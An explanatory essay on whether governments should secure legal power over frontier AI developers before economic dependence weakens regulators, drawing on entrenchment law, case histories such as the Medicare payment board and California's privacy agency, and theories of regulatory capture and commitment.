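# Securing regulatory authority over AI before developers become economically indispensable

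## Why the timing of regulation matters

Governments regulate an industry by giving a public body legal power to demand information, set standards, impose fines, and sometimes keep a product off the market. Many governments are still deciding whether to create such powers over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and how strong to make them. Some AI governance strategists argue that these powers must be in law before too much of the economy depends on the systems. After that, they argue, governments may not dare to restrict the handful of companies that develop them.

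Concern about the timing of regulation predates AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a dilemma that the historian of science David Collingridge drew from nuclear power, pollution and the car. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harms to control it well. By the time the harms are clear, so many people have a stake in the technology that they can obstruct control. Advocates of early authority over AI stress that regulation gets harder with time, while their critics stress how little is known early on.

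### Some basic terms

Legislatures pass laws, called statutes, that are often too general to tell a company exactly what to do, so they create agencies, public bodies with their own staff and budgets, to work out the details. A United States (US) agency does this through rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone, answers the material ones, and issues a final rule that companies can challenge in court. A standing power is a power that an agency already holds under a statute and can use without new legislation. Licensing is among the strongest because it forbids an activity until a public authority permits it, while most other rules let a company act before the agency responds.

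Any such regime needs a trigger, a measurable condition that makes a duty apply to a company or model. AI laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Some laws add a revenue test. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though laws define them differently. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager instead defined frontier models as highly capable systems that could severely threaten public safety and global security. They expected that training one would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so regulation would reach only a few rich companies.

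In a federal country, federal law can also displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. The federal law may replace the state's duty with an equally strong one, a weaker one, or none.

### The argument and its weak points

Set out as steps, the case for acting early runs like this:

1. A regulator's leverage over a firm depends on the cost of saying no to it.
2. That cost rises as the economy comes to rely on the firm.
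3. Powers that already exist are cheaper to keep than new powers are to win later.
4. Governments should therefore obtain the powers early.

The most intuitive argument for regulating early is that regulators lose leverage once the economy depends on a developer. If blocking a model would cripple hospitals or wipe out savings, its developer can treat a regulator's threat to block it as a bluff. The best counterargument is that a regulator can refuse one firm without refusing the technology, since customers can move to a rival. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, doubted that this works for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, because so many other companies have tied their plans to it that its failure might bring down much of the industry. Switching to a rival also doesn't help when all frontier models share the same danger and the regulator has to refuse every developer at once.

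Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, gave a detailed explanation of why regulating a new technology becomes harder over time for US agencies. Before an agency can make a rule, it has to answer skeptical comments and usually show that the benefits justify the costs, and it must then be able to defend the rule in court. It lacks the data to do this for a new technology, so it waits. Meanwhile, the start-ups hire lobbyists, form a trade association and take on workers, and the public gets used to the product. Wansley uses the hypothetical example of mobile phones causing cancer. Restricting them would probably have been possible in the early 1990s, when few Americans had one, but would be much harder now even if no company lobbied.

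Wansley's cases were fracking, e-cigarettes and, more tentatively, driverless cars, and Wansley concedes that the pattern can't be proved in the abstract. Regulation of e-cigarettes was long delayed, but the industry did not manage to make the delay permanent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes in May 2016, within months of the article's publication.

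Regulators often catch up with a technology after it spreads, because growth makes harm more visible and remedies cheaper. This is the strongest reason to doubt that control gets harder with time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of car exhaust, where millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators made manufacturers clean them up. The article counts this as success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, which describes general-purpose AI rather well. The record of late regulation is therefore less reassuring for AI than for car exhaust.

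Existing regulatory powers have an advantage because a bill to repeal them can die in committee, in the second chamber or on an executive's desk. Supporters must get past the same obstacles to create a power in the first place. Wansley adds that these obstacles also protect inaction, because a failure to legislate at the right moment can entrench a lightly regulated status quo. However, opponents of a power may not need to repeal it if they can cut the agency's budget or appoint a head who declines to act.

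The main objection to regulating early is that a legislature may build the law around a misunderstanding. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that policymakers who know little turn to the dominant companies for expertise, which makes regulatory capture, where the industry steers regulation towards its own interests, more likely. Anderljung and colleagues favored regulation but listed capture and the locking-in of ineffective standards among their open questions.

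Wansley proposed letting agencies act before they make a rule. An agency could impose a temporary moratorium and run experiments, but would then have to make a proper rule or lift the ban. Wansley accepts that randomized trials may be neither feasible nor ethical for catastrophic risks. Even without experiments, though, a government can secure the power to inspect or halt a model well before it knows which models it will want to halt.

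### How indispensable are AI developers?

A firm is economically indispensable when it matters so much to output, investment, defense or public services that governments fear the consequences of restricting it. The idea is close to "too big to fail", which Axios (2025), in an article about OpenAI, explained as the belief that a government would not let a company fail because it would take the economy down with it. Unlike a government deciding whether to bail out a struggling firm, a regulator may have to restrict one that is thriving.

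By late 2026, measures of AI's economic and political weight were large, though they need careful reading. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, put 41 AI-related companies at 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The basket includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment but leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet listed their shares, so it measures exposure to the AI boom more than the weight of the developers. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimated that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to US growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) showed that imports of computers and chips, which national accounts subtract, roughly offset computer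 and software investment in third-quarter growth. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the November midterm elections.

The midterms also hinted at the economic harm that restricting AI developers might cause. US shares fell sharply that week, and 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg's analysis, blamed fear that newly elected Democrats would slow the building of data centers. The report also cited a Bloomberg review of more than 70 pension funds, which found that about 44% of their share holdings were in technology. Politicians who restrict AI developers may therefore have to answer to pension holders who have never bought an AI product. Most other countries have a different problem because they depend on foreign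 suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, which leaves other countries exposed to decisions by foreign firms and governments.

Still, economic weight has not reliably gotten AI companies what they want. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that officials dismissed any financial rescue for the industry. Leicht argues that a rescue would struggle to win support because AI developers employ few people, other firms could reuse much of their equipment, and the public dislikes them. Election results support the last point. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and that the super PAC network favoring light regulation lost the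 competitive general-election race on which it had spent most. A rival network backed by Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards. If developers are becoming indispensable, the process is incomplete.

### Five routes of weakening

Suppose a government does obtain the power early. Its opponents then have five ways to undo it.

- Repeal removes the power outright. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had made developers report their largest training runs.
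- Amendment leaves the law standing and narrows it. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a US bank automatically faces stricter federal supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.
- Starvation takes away money or staff. Congress cut the budget of the Internal Revenue Service during the 2010s, and the agency audited a shrinking share of tax returns under unchanged legal powers.
- Non-use leaves a power on the books while nobody exercises it. The FDA gained the power to extend its tobacco rules to new products in 2009, and did not apply it to e-cigarettes until 2016.
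- Displacement hands the matter to another law or level of government. A House draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described would override state AI laws for three years.

All of these routes except outright repeal can leave the agency in place, so it can survive after it stops protecting the public. Several groups have reasons to keep it even if it never refuses anything. Its staff want to keep their jobs, and legislators like to have a body they can summon to hearings. The regulated companies may prefer a mild regulator to none, because it reassures customers and gives the companies an argument against stricter state laws.

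The trigger for regulation can also stop working without anyone noticing. A statute could keep its threshold of 10^26 FLOP while developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less compute. The agency would then have the same staff but supervise a shrinking share of the danger. The durability of its authority depends on whether it can still refuse a powerful company something it wants, and sometimes does.

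### The law in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States yet places binding safety duties on frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the White House briefly explored government review of new models in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. Bills are circulating, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one Senate draft would also override state laws. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier-AI laws that require developers to publish a safety framework and assess their models' risks. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers more models and a wider range of harms than any of these state laws. Even without an AI statute, the US government can use existing powers from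 other fields to restrict a frontier developer. On June 12, it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No one can test experimentally how delaying regulation changes its outcome, so the case for early authority rests on several kinds of indirect evidence. Legal doctrine determines how far one legislature can bind the next, but it is no guide to whether the next will want to undo what it inherits. Theories of capture and commitment explain why, and under what conditions, companies might succeed in weakening a regulator. Even a plausible mechanism may be rare in practice, and estimating how rare requires evidence from actual cases.

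Statistical studies of how long agencies and laws last can supply base rates and test whether features such as an independent board are associated with longer survival. They mostly measure whether an organization or statute still exists, so they can miss agencies starved of funding and powers that go unused. It is also hard to tell from them whether these features cause survival, because legislatures may give the strongest protections to the agencies that already have the most support.

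Case histories are better for detecting quiet decline, since a historian can follow a power from its enactment through each attempt to weaken it. But the choice of cases can mislead, because the agencies people remember tend to be the great survivors and the notorious failures. The Tobin Project similarly criticized older research on capture, much of which relied on selective history and simple correlations that no longer suffice as evidence. It also treats capture as a matter of degree, so a single case can show a regulator losing some of its independence and keeping the rest.

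The AI bills and laws since 2023 are more direct evidence than analogies with reactors or medicines, because they involve the companies and technology at issue. But the record is very short. It can show which provisions companies fought and which ones legislators gave up, but very little yet about whether the powers legislators did enact will survive once the economy depends far more on AI.

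## What the law lets one legislature fix for the next

A legislature that expects pressure from AI companies might try to protect its regulator in the statute itself, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal. Legal scholars call making a law harder to undo than to enact entrenchment. They call it formal when the obstacle is a legal rule, like the two-thirds requirement, and functional when the obstacle is practical, such as millions of voters who would lose money if the law were repealed. Constitutions routinely entrench rules, but ordinary statutes in Britain and the United States have very little power to do so.

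### The rule and its exceptions

The rule that one legislature cannot bind the next reached American law from England. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s taught law on both sides of the Atlantic, reasoned that Parliament has no superior on earth, and that an earlier Parliament able to bind a later one would be its superior. In 1885 the jurist A.V. Dicey declared that Parliament could change any law. But he had to account for the Acts that united England with Scotland and then Britain with Ireland, parts of which were meant to last forever. Later Parliaments overrode some of those parts, which Dicey took as proof of the rule. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) saw the provisions as evidence against it, because they had lasted longer than many constitutions.

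The best-known statement of the rule comes from an English property dispute, *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934). A 1919 Act set the compensation for land that public authorities took compulsorily, and provided that inconsistent terms in other Acts would have no effect. A 1925 housing Act then set lower compensation for slum property. The owners argued that the 1919 terms still applied. The Court of Appeal held that Parliament could not dictate the form of later laws, so the 1925 Act overrode the 1919 Act wherever they conflicted, without having to mention it.

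Legislatures have had more success when they set the procedure for a later repeal, a rule lawyers call a "manner and form" requirement. In 1929 the Australian state of New South Wales passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish its upper house or to repeal the law itself. After a change of government, both houses passed bills to do both without one. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), the Privy Council in London, then the state's final court of appeal, held that the bills could not become law without a referendum. But the state legislature was not sovereign, and a British statute of 1865 obliged it to follow whatever manner and form its own laws prescribed for constitutional changes.

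The British Parliament has no such law above it, and it is unclear whether it could bind itself in the same way. *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005) upheld a hunting ban that had become law without the consent of the House of Lords, under earlier Acts that reduced the Lords' power. Lord Steyn and Baroness Hale suggested that if Parliament could make legislating easier for some purposes, it could perhaps also make it harder, by requiring a special majority or a referendum. Their remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they bind no court. Later practice suggests that such a requirement might be easy to avoid. A 2011 Act required a two-thirds vote of the House of Commons to call an early election. When the government failed to win that vote in October 2019, it introduced an ordinary bill the next day, which needed only a simple majority, and secured the election that way.

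American courts apply the same rule. Ohio once "permanently established" a county seat in the town of Canfield, and the US Supreme Court let a later legislature move it. Congress "perpetually dedicated" land in Washington as Rock Creek Park, then authorized a fire station there. Neighbors sued because they had paid special charges for the benefit of living near the park. In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), the Court said the dedication expressed the will of one Congress and did not bind later ones. Posner and Vermeule think the Court mostly avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly.

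A government can, however, sign contracts that make it expensive for its successors to change the law. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy lenders to take over failing ones by promising that the buyers could count goodwill, an accounting asset, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress outlawed this in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court left the new law in force but held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

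This exception would probably help AI companies more than their regulators. A contract protects the parties who sign it, and these don't usually include the public that a regulator serves. If a government promised a developer stable rules in return for building data centers, a later legislature could still tighten those rules, but taxpayers might have to compensate the developer.

### Should legislatures be able to bind their successors?

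Posner and Vermeule argue that the rule against entrenchment has no good justification and that lawyers should abandon it. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. A simple majority could apparently lift the ban anyway by repealing the two-thirds requirement first. They solve this with a clause that also protects itself, so that repealing either the clause or the ban requires a two-thirds vote.

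They then compare this clause with a more familiar way of constraining later legislatures. Suppose the legislature instead replaced the park's smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wanted bicycles there would have to pay to repave them. Nobody thinks the gravel is unconstitutional, so they ask why anyone should object to the two-thirds requirement. Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, also force a later legislature to act if it wants to keep the law, and courts accept them too.

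Entrenchment can also help legislators who don't trust themselves. Posner and Vermeule give the example of US military base closures. Members of Congress agreed that some bases had to close, but each expected to give in to local voters. Letting an independent commission choose the bases made it harder to give in, even though a simple majority could still have repealed the arrangement. Legislators who expect AI companies to become more persuasive have a similar reason to commit themselves early.

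The gravel comparison has a weakness, because any majority willing to pay can repave a path. A two-thirds requirement can stop a majority however much it would spend. A bare majority could also impose a requirement that it could not have met itself. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, defended the traditional rule on constitutional and democratic grounds. Posner and Vermeule had argued that the democratic objection would also count against constitutions, since they too frustrate present majorities. But adopting a constitution usually takes much broader agreement than passing an ordinary statute.

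Entrenchment also makes it more harmful to base a law on a misunderstanding, because it stops later legislators from using what they have learned. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, adds that changing a law takes some fixed effort however small the change, so updating an outdated law is worthwhile only if the change is major, but entrenchment encourages only minor changes. A two-thirds vote requirement for amendments would therefore suit a power to inspect models better than a training-compute threshold, which can go out of date.

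The most damaging objection in practice is about enforcement. Posner and Vermeule claim that a later legislature is legally bound, but take no position on whether courts should enforce this. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, argues that this omission makes their case incoherent. Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that some entrenched rules work without courts. Their main example was the US Senate, which requires 60 votes to end debate on most matters and has another rule that keeps its rules in force from one Congress to the next. In 2002 they could write that later Senates had obeyed these rules. But in 2013 and again in 2017, simple majorities set new precedents that abolished the 60-vote requirement for nominations. The requirement held until a majority wanted something badly enough to abolish it, and an AI regulator would need protection in just that situation.

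American law does allow a milder device, a clause saying that later statutes override an earlier one only if they do so expressly. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs federal rulemaking, contains such a clause. But in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court applied new, lighter penalties for crack cocaine to some earlier offenders despite an old clause that preserved past criminal penalties unless a new law expressly ended them. The Court reasoned that one Congress cannot force another to use particular words. A similar clause in an AI statute might keep legislators from accidentally repealing it while they were focused on something else, but it would not stop them from repealing it deliberately.

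### Durability without a legal bar

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) points out that courts and scholars worry about formal entrenchment while largely ignoring functional entrenchment, which can achieve the same result. Its leading example is Social Security, the US public pension program. Congress could repeal the program by ordinary majority, but President Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that nobody would dare, partly by having workers pay contributions that made them feel they had earned their pensions.

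They describe three ways to entrench a policy functionally. Politicians can strengthen the policy's supporters or weaken its opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or move decisions to a body that listens more to the policy's supporters. A government that wanted lasting climate policy, for example, could create tradable emissions permits, whose owners would lobby to keep the scheme. It could also drive polluting industries abroad, or give broad powers to a sympathetic environmental agency.

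An AI regulator would find Social Security hard to copy. Pensioners receive a check every month, while the main benefit of AI safety regulation is preventing accidents, and nobody knows whom those accidents would have hurt. The closest substitute for pensioners may be businesses that profit from the rules, such as firms that audit models. They would fight repeal, but they might be content with a regulator that demanded many audits and never blocked anything.

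Opponents of regulation can use the same methods. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted public-sector unions, which had helped fund and organize Democratic campaigns. The economy's growing dependence on AI developers could also work as functional entrenchment, even if nobody intended it, because businesses resist changes to the rules they planned around. If those rules already allow a regulator to stop a release, businesses can prepare for that possibility by keeping a second supplier, provided the regulator uses the power often enough for them to take it seriously.

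### The Medicare board that Congress repealed anyway

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 made one of the clearest modern American attempts at formal entrenchment when it created the Independent Payment Advisory Board. The board's 15 experts would propose savings in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, whenever its spending was on course to grow faster than a target. The proposals would take effect automatically unless Congress acted to stop or replace them. This was meant to spare unpopular cuts from depending on legislators whom doctors and hospitals could lobby.

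The Act also restricted the Board's abolition. It provided for a special resolution that members had to introduce by February 1, 2017, and that three-fifths of all members in each house had to pass by August 15 of that year. Congress passed no such resolution, but in February 2018 it repealed the Board in a large budget act. The Senate passed the act by 71 votes to 28. The repeal took effect even though the House vote, 240 to 186, was well short of three-fifths of its members.

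By then the Board had few defenders. No president had appointed a member, and Medicare spending had never grown fast enough to trigger a proposal. Doctors, hospitals and drug companies opposed it, as did many legislators in both parties, while the taxpayers who stood to gain had barely heard of it. Inactivity had weakened the Board well before its repeal. The clause may have discouraged some earlier attempts at repeal, but it could not make up for the Board's lack of supporters.

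### California's privacy agency

Unlike Congress, California's voters can pass a law that later legislatures cannot freely change. Under the state constitution, the legislature may amend a law passed by ballot initiative only if the initiative allows it or voters approve the change. Proposition 24, which voters passed in 2020, strengthened the state's privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to enforce it. It lets the legislature amend the law by simple majority, but only in ways that are consistent with the measure's purposes and further them.

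Courts have enforced clauses like this against the legislature. Proposition 103, a 1988 initiative that regulated insurance rates, limited amendments to those that furthered its purposes. The legislature later exempted surety insurers, and in *Amwest v. Wilson* (1995) the California Supreme Court struck down the exemption. As in *Trethowan*, the limit was binding because a higher law supported it. Here that law was the state constitution, which doesn't bind Congress, so Congress could still displace Proposition 24 with a federal privacy statute.

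A more immediate problem with Proposition 24 was that it did not stop the agency from weakening its own proposed rules. It required the agency to write rules on businesses' use of automated decision-making, including people's right to opt out. The draft that entered formal rulemaking in late 2024 covered technology that replaced human decision-makers or substantially helped them decide. Businesses objected to the cost, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency that the rules could threaten California's lead in technology. The agency then dropped the draft's references to artificial intelligence, removed behavioral advertising from the automated-decision rules, and limited them to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Its board adopted the narrower version in July 2025.

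The agency gave up much of the draft's reach without any change to the statute. This was not necessarily regulatory capture, since Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24 and then joined the agency's board, also thought the draft went too far. But the initiative protected the text of the law much better than it protected the people who apply it. The governor appoints two of the agency's five board members, including the chair, and all five serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them.

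### Protecting commissioners from dismissal

Congress long put certain federal agencies under groups of commissioners who served fixed terms and whom the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has had this design since 1914. When President Roosevelt fired the commissioner William Humphrey over policy in 1933, Humphrey sued for back pay, and his executor continued the case after he died. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on dismissal, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created many more such agencies.

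Protection from dismissal does not always favor strong regulation, because it also protects commissioners who don't want to use their agency's powers. Humphrey was a conservative who had called the FTC an instrument of oppression and had close ties to lumber companies the agency had investigated.

The Supreme Court ended the protection for the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired the commissioners Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that the firings were lawful, and it overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal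 court, and the Court considered all of these powers executive.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling extends beyond the FTC and that members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception, because the Court upheld its protection the same day on the basis of its distinct history. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve vote was five to four and that Lisa Cook, a governor of the bank, could stay in office while the case over her dismissal continued. The Court did not decide whether the ruling covers specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, or bodies that exercise no executive power.

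That last category could matter for AI. The Supreme Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. A body that tested AI models and reported to Congress might therefore be able to keep protected members, but one that could fine a developer or block a model almost certainly could not. In the federal government, legal independence is now most plausible for the bodies with the least power to restrict companies. The ruling does not cover state agencies because it rests on the US president's powers.

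"Independent" agencies keep their statutory powers, but the president can now direct how they use them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted that Congress would have delegated so much had it foreseen this. Congress would struggle to take the powers back, because a president would probably veto the bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. An AI regulator's powers might therefore be fairly safe from repeal under a president who valued them, yet go unused whenever that president sided with developers.

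Congress can still regulate how agencies act. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority for decisions. Where a commission has seats for both parties, a supermajority rule would give the minority party a veto. But a president can now fire that party's commissioners, and a quorum rule may then leave the agency unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump fired one member, Gwynne Wilcox. Losing a quorum helps AI developers if the law lets them release a model unless the regulator objects, because the regulator can no longer stop them. If they need a license first, it hurts them, and they have a strong interest in getting the regulator working again.

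## Theories of capture and commitment

Ordinary law cannot stop a determined majority from undoing a regulator's powers, so whether those powers survive depends largely on who wants to undo them and how well those people organize. Theories of capture explain why an industry may come to steer its regulator. Theories of commitment explain how the politicians who create an agency try to protect it from their successors, and what drawbacks that protection has.

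### Why industries out-organize the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue interests that all their members share. Each member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups have less trouble, because one member's share of the gain may be big enough to justify paying for the whole campaign.

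Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers would usually beat unorganized consumers (ProMarket, 2021). US limits on oil imports were a good example. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) put their cost to Americans at $5 billion a year at least, or roughly $25 a person. Few people would organize a campaign over $25, but oil companies stood to gain enough to employ full-time lobbyists.

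Stigler argued chiefly that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Industries want subsidies, fixed prices, curbs on substitute products and, above all, control over the entry of new rivals. They usually prefer this control to cash, because cash would attract new firms to share it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had allowed no new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

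Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat. These three factors explained half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The farmers' influence suggests that the railroads faced real opposition.

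Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, built this kind of opposition into a model in 1976. A politician who sets an industry's price loses consumers' support as the price rises and gains the industry's support as its profits rise. The politician therefore raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. This usually leaves the price below what a monopolist would charge, so the industry gets only part of what it wants.

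Peltzman's model also predicts that regulators favor consumers more during booms and producers more during slumps. This counts against the idea that AI developers will become harder to regulate as they prosper. But the politician in Peltzman's model only divides an industry's profits, while a government that relies on AI for defense or hospitals could lose much more than campaign support.

Large companies can also benefit from rules they never asked for. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, whose compliance costs drove many small banks out of business. In his later, less absolute reading of Stigler, Peltzman allows that such rules may still do more good than harm.

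An older theory holds that agencies weaken with age. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle that starts with a long public campaign against an industry's abuses. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced. Its supporters then move on to other causes while the industry stays engaged, so the mature commission grows cautious and adopts the industry's outlook. In old age it mostly protects the companies it regulates.

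If Bernstein was right, an AI regulator created early might be passive by the time the economy depended on AI. But his stages have no fixed length, which makes the theory hard to test. Agencies can also recover. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter cite research showing that US mine-safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicized disasters.

### What counts as capture

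Bernstein and later scholars relied heavily on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the Commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while becoming friendlier to the railroads as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter is only one interested observer's prediction, not direct evidence of what the Commission did.

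They set a much stricter standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Under this standard, showing that a company had a motive or benefited is not enough to infer capture. The economist Kip Viscusi, for example, noticed that large textile companies stopped seeking changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. Viscusi explained that the limits now kept out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also last through inertia, broad public support, or the many obstacles to changing American policy. On either account, compliance left the rule's likely opponents with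 little reason to attack it.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Carpenter and Moss consider the closest fit, does not clearly meet it. They accept that they may miss some real cases, but think false diagnoses are currently far more common.

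Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains from regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Suppose a rule brings $10 billion in benefits and costs $4 billion. If industry influence destroys $3 billion of the benefits, capture is weak, because the public still comes out $3 billion ahead. If it destroys $7 billion, capture is strong, because the public ends up $1 billion behind. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

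Stigler worried about industries that obtain regulation to keep out rivals, but an industry can also capture a regulator to weaken it. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. Companies would be engaging in it if they deliberately kept an agency short of money or persuaded it not to use its powers, against the public interest.

### Designing an agency to outlast its founders

Politicians who create an agency know that it may later drift from what they agreed. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained why they often can't correct it. Suppose that on a ten-point scale of strictness the House prefers 3, the Senate 6 and the president 8, and that they settle on 6. If the agency enforces the law at 4, the House will block any bill to restore the original deal, because it prefers 4 to 6. An AI regulator could likewise weaken its rules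 as long as one chamber or the president preferred the weaker rules to the original deal.

The paper concludes that legislators do better to constrain an agency in advance, through its procedures. They can require public notice and hearings, which give supporters of the original deal time to react before policy changes. They can decide who carries the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a product is safe before selling it, whereas for most chemicals, when the paper appeared, the government had to show danger. Legislators can also give the agency enough money to gather its own information, so it depends less on the industry's.

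These procedures "stack the deck" for the groups the winning coalition wants to favor. They also work as an autopilot, because the agency's policy changes with those groups' preferences, without new legislation. This could be a problem for AI if developers were among the favored groups at the start, because the agency would tend to follow them as their commercial interests changed.

However, procedures don't always favor the groups they are meant to favor. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla (1998) studied public comments on a reform of how Medicare pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was supposed to help.

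The political scientist Terry Moe stressed that an agency's opponents also help design it. Supporters rarely have enough votes to ignore opponents, so they accept compromises that weaken the agency. When Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, it gave rulemaking and inspections to the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration, but gave research to a different department and appeals to a separate commission. According to the reading notes in adambrown.info's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, Moe thought that opponents would keep trying to hamper an agency, but that the choices made at its creation usually last longest. A weakness that AI companies win in the first statute could therefore be harder to remove than one they win later.

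An agency's own supporters may also weaken it because they fear losing power. They write detailed rules and deadlines to constrain a future hostile administrator, but these also make the agency slower and less adaptable under a friendly one. Supporters have a strong reason to do this only if they expect to lose elections soon.

Murray Horn's *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995) treats the durability of rules as something legislators sell to their supporters. Ignoring interest, a rule worth $10 million a year to its supporters has an expected total value of $50 million if it has an 80% chance of surviving each year, and $200 million if the chance is 95%. Supporters should therefore accept a rule half as strong in return for the better odds. But a legislature that makes an agency harder for itself to control also makes the agency's mistakes harder to correct.

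### How much time a higher barrier buys

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows why making a law harder to change may buy less time than expected. Suppose weakening the law costs the industry a fixed amount C in lobbying, campaign money and lost goodwill. Success would be worth V0 today, and this value grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it is V0·e^(gt). An attack pays once the value reaches the cost, at:

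t = ln(C/V0)/g

If C is $1 billion, V0 is $100 million and the industry's stake doubles every year, an attack becomes profitable after about 3.3 years. Raising C tenfold, to $10 billion, delays this to about 6.6 years. A tenfold increase always adds ln(10)/g years, however high C already was. If the stake doubled only every three years, the same increase would add about ten years.

The most questionable assumption is that the stake keeps growing exponentially. If it levels off below C, an attack never pays. The stake also differs from the companies' size, because it is what they would gain from weakening the law. A duty to publish a safety report might cost a giant developer little more than a small one, whereas the power to block a release costs a developer more as its models become more profitable.

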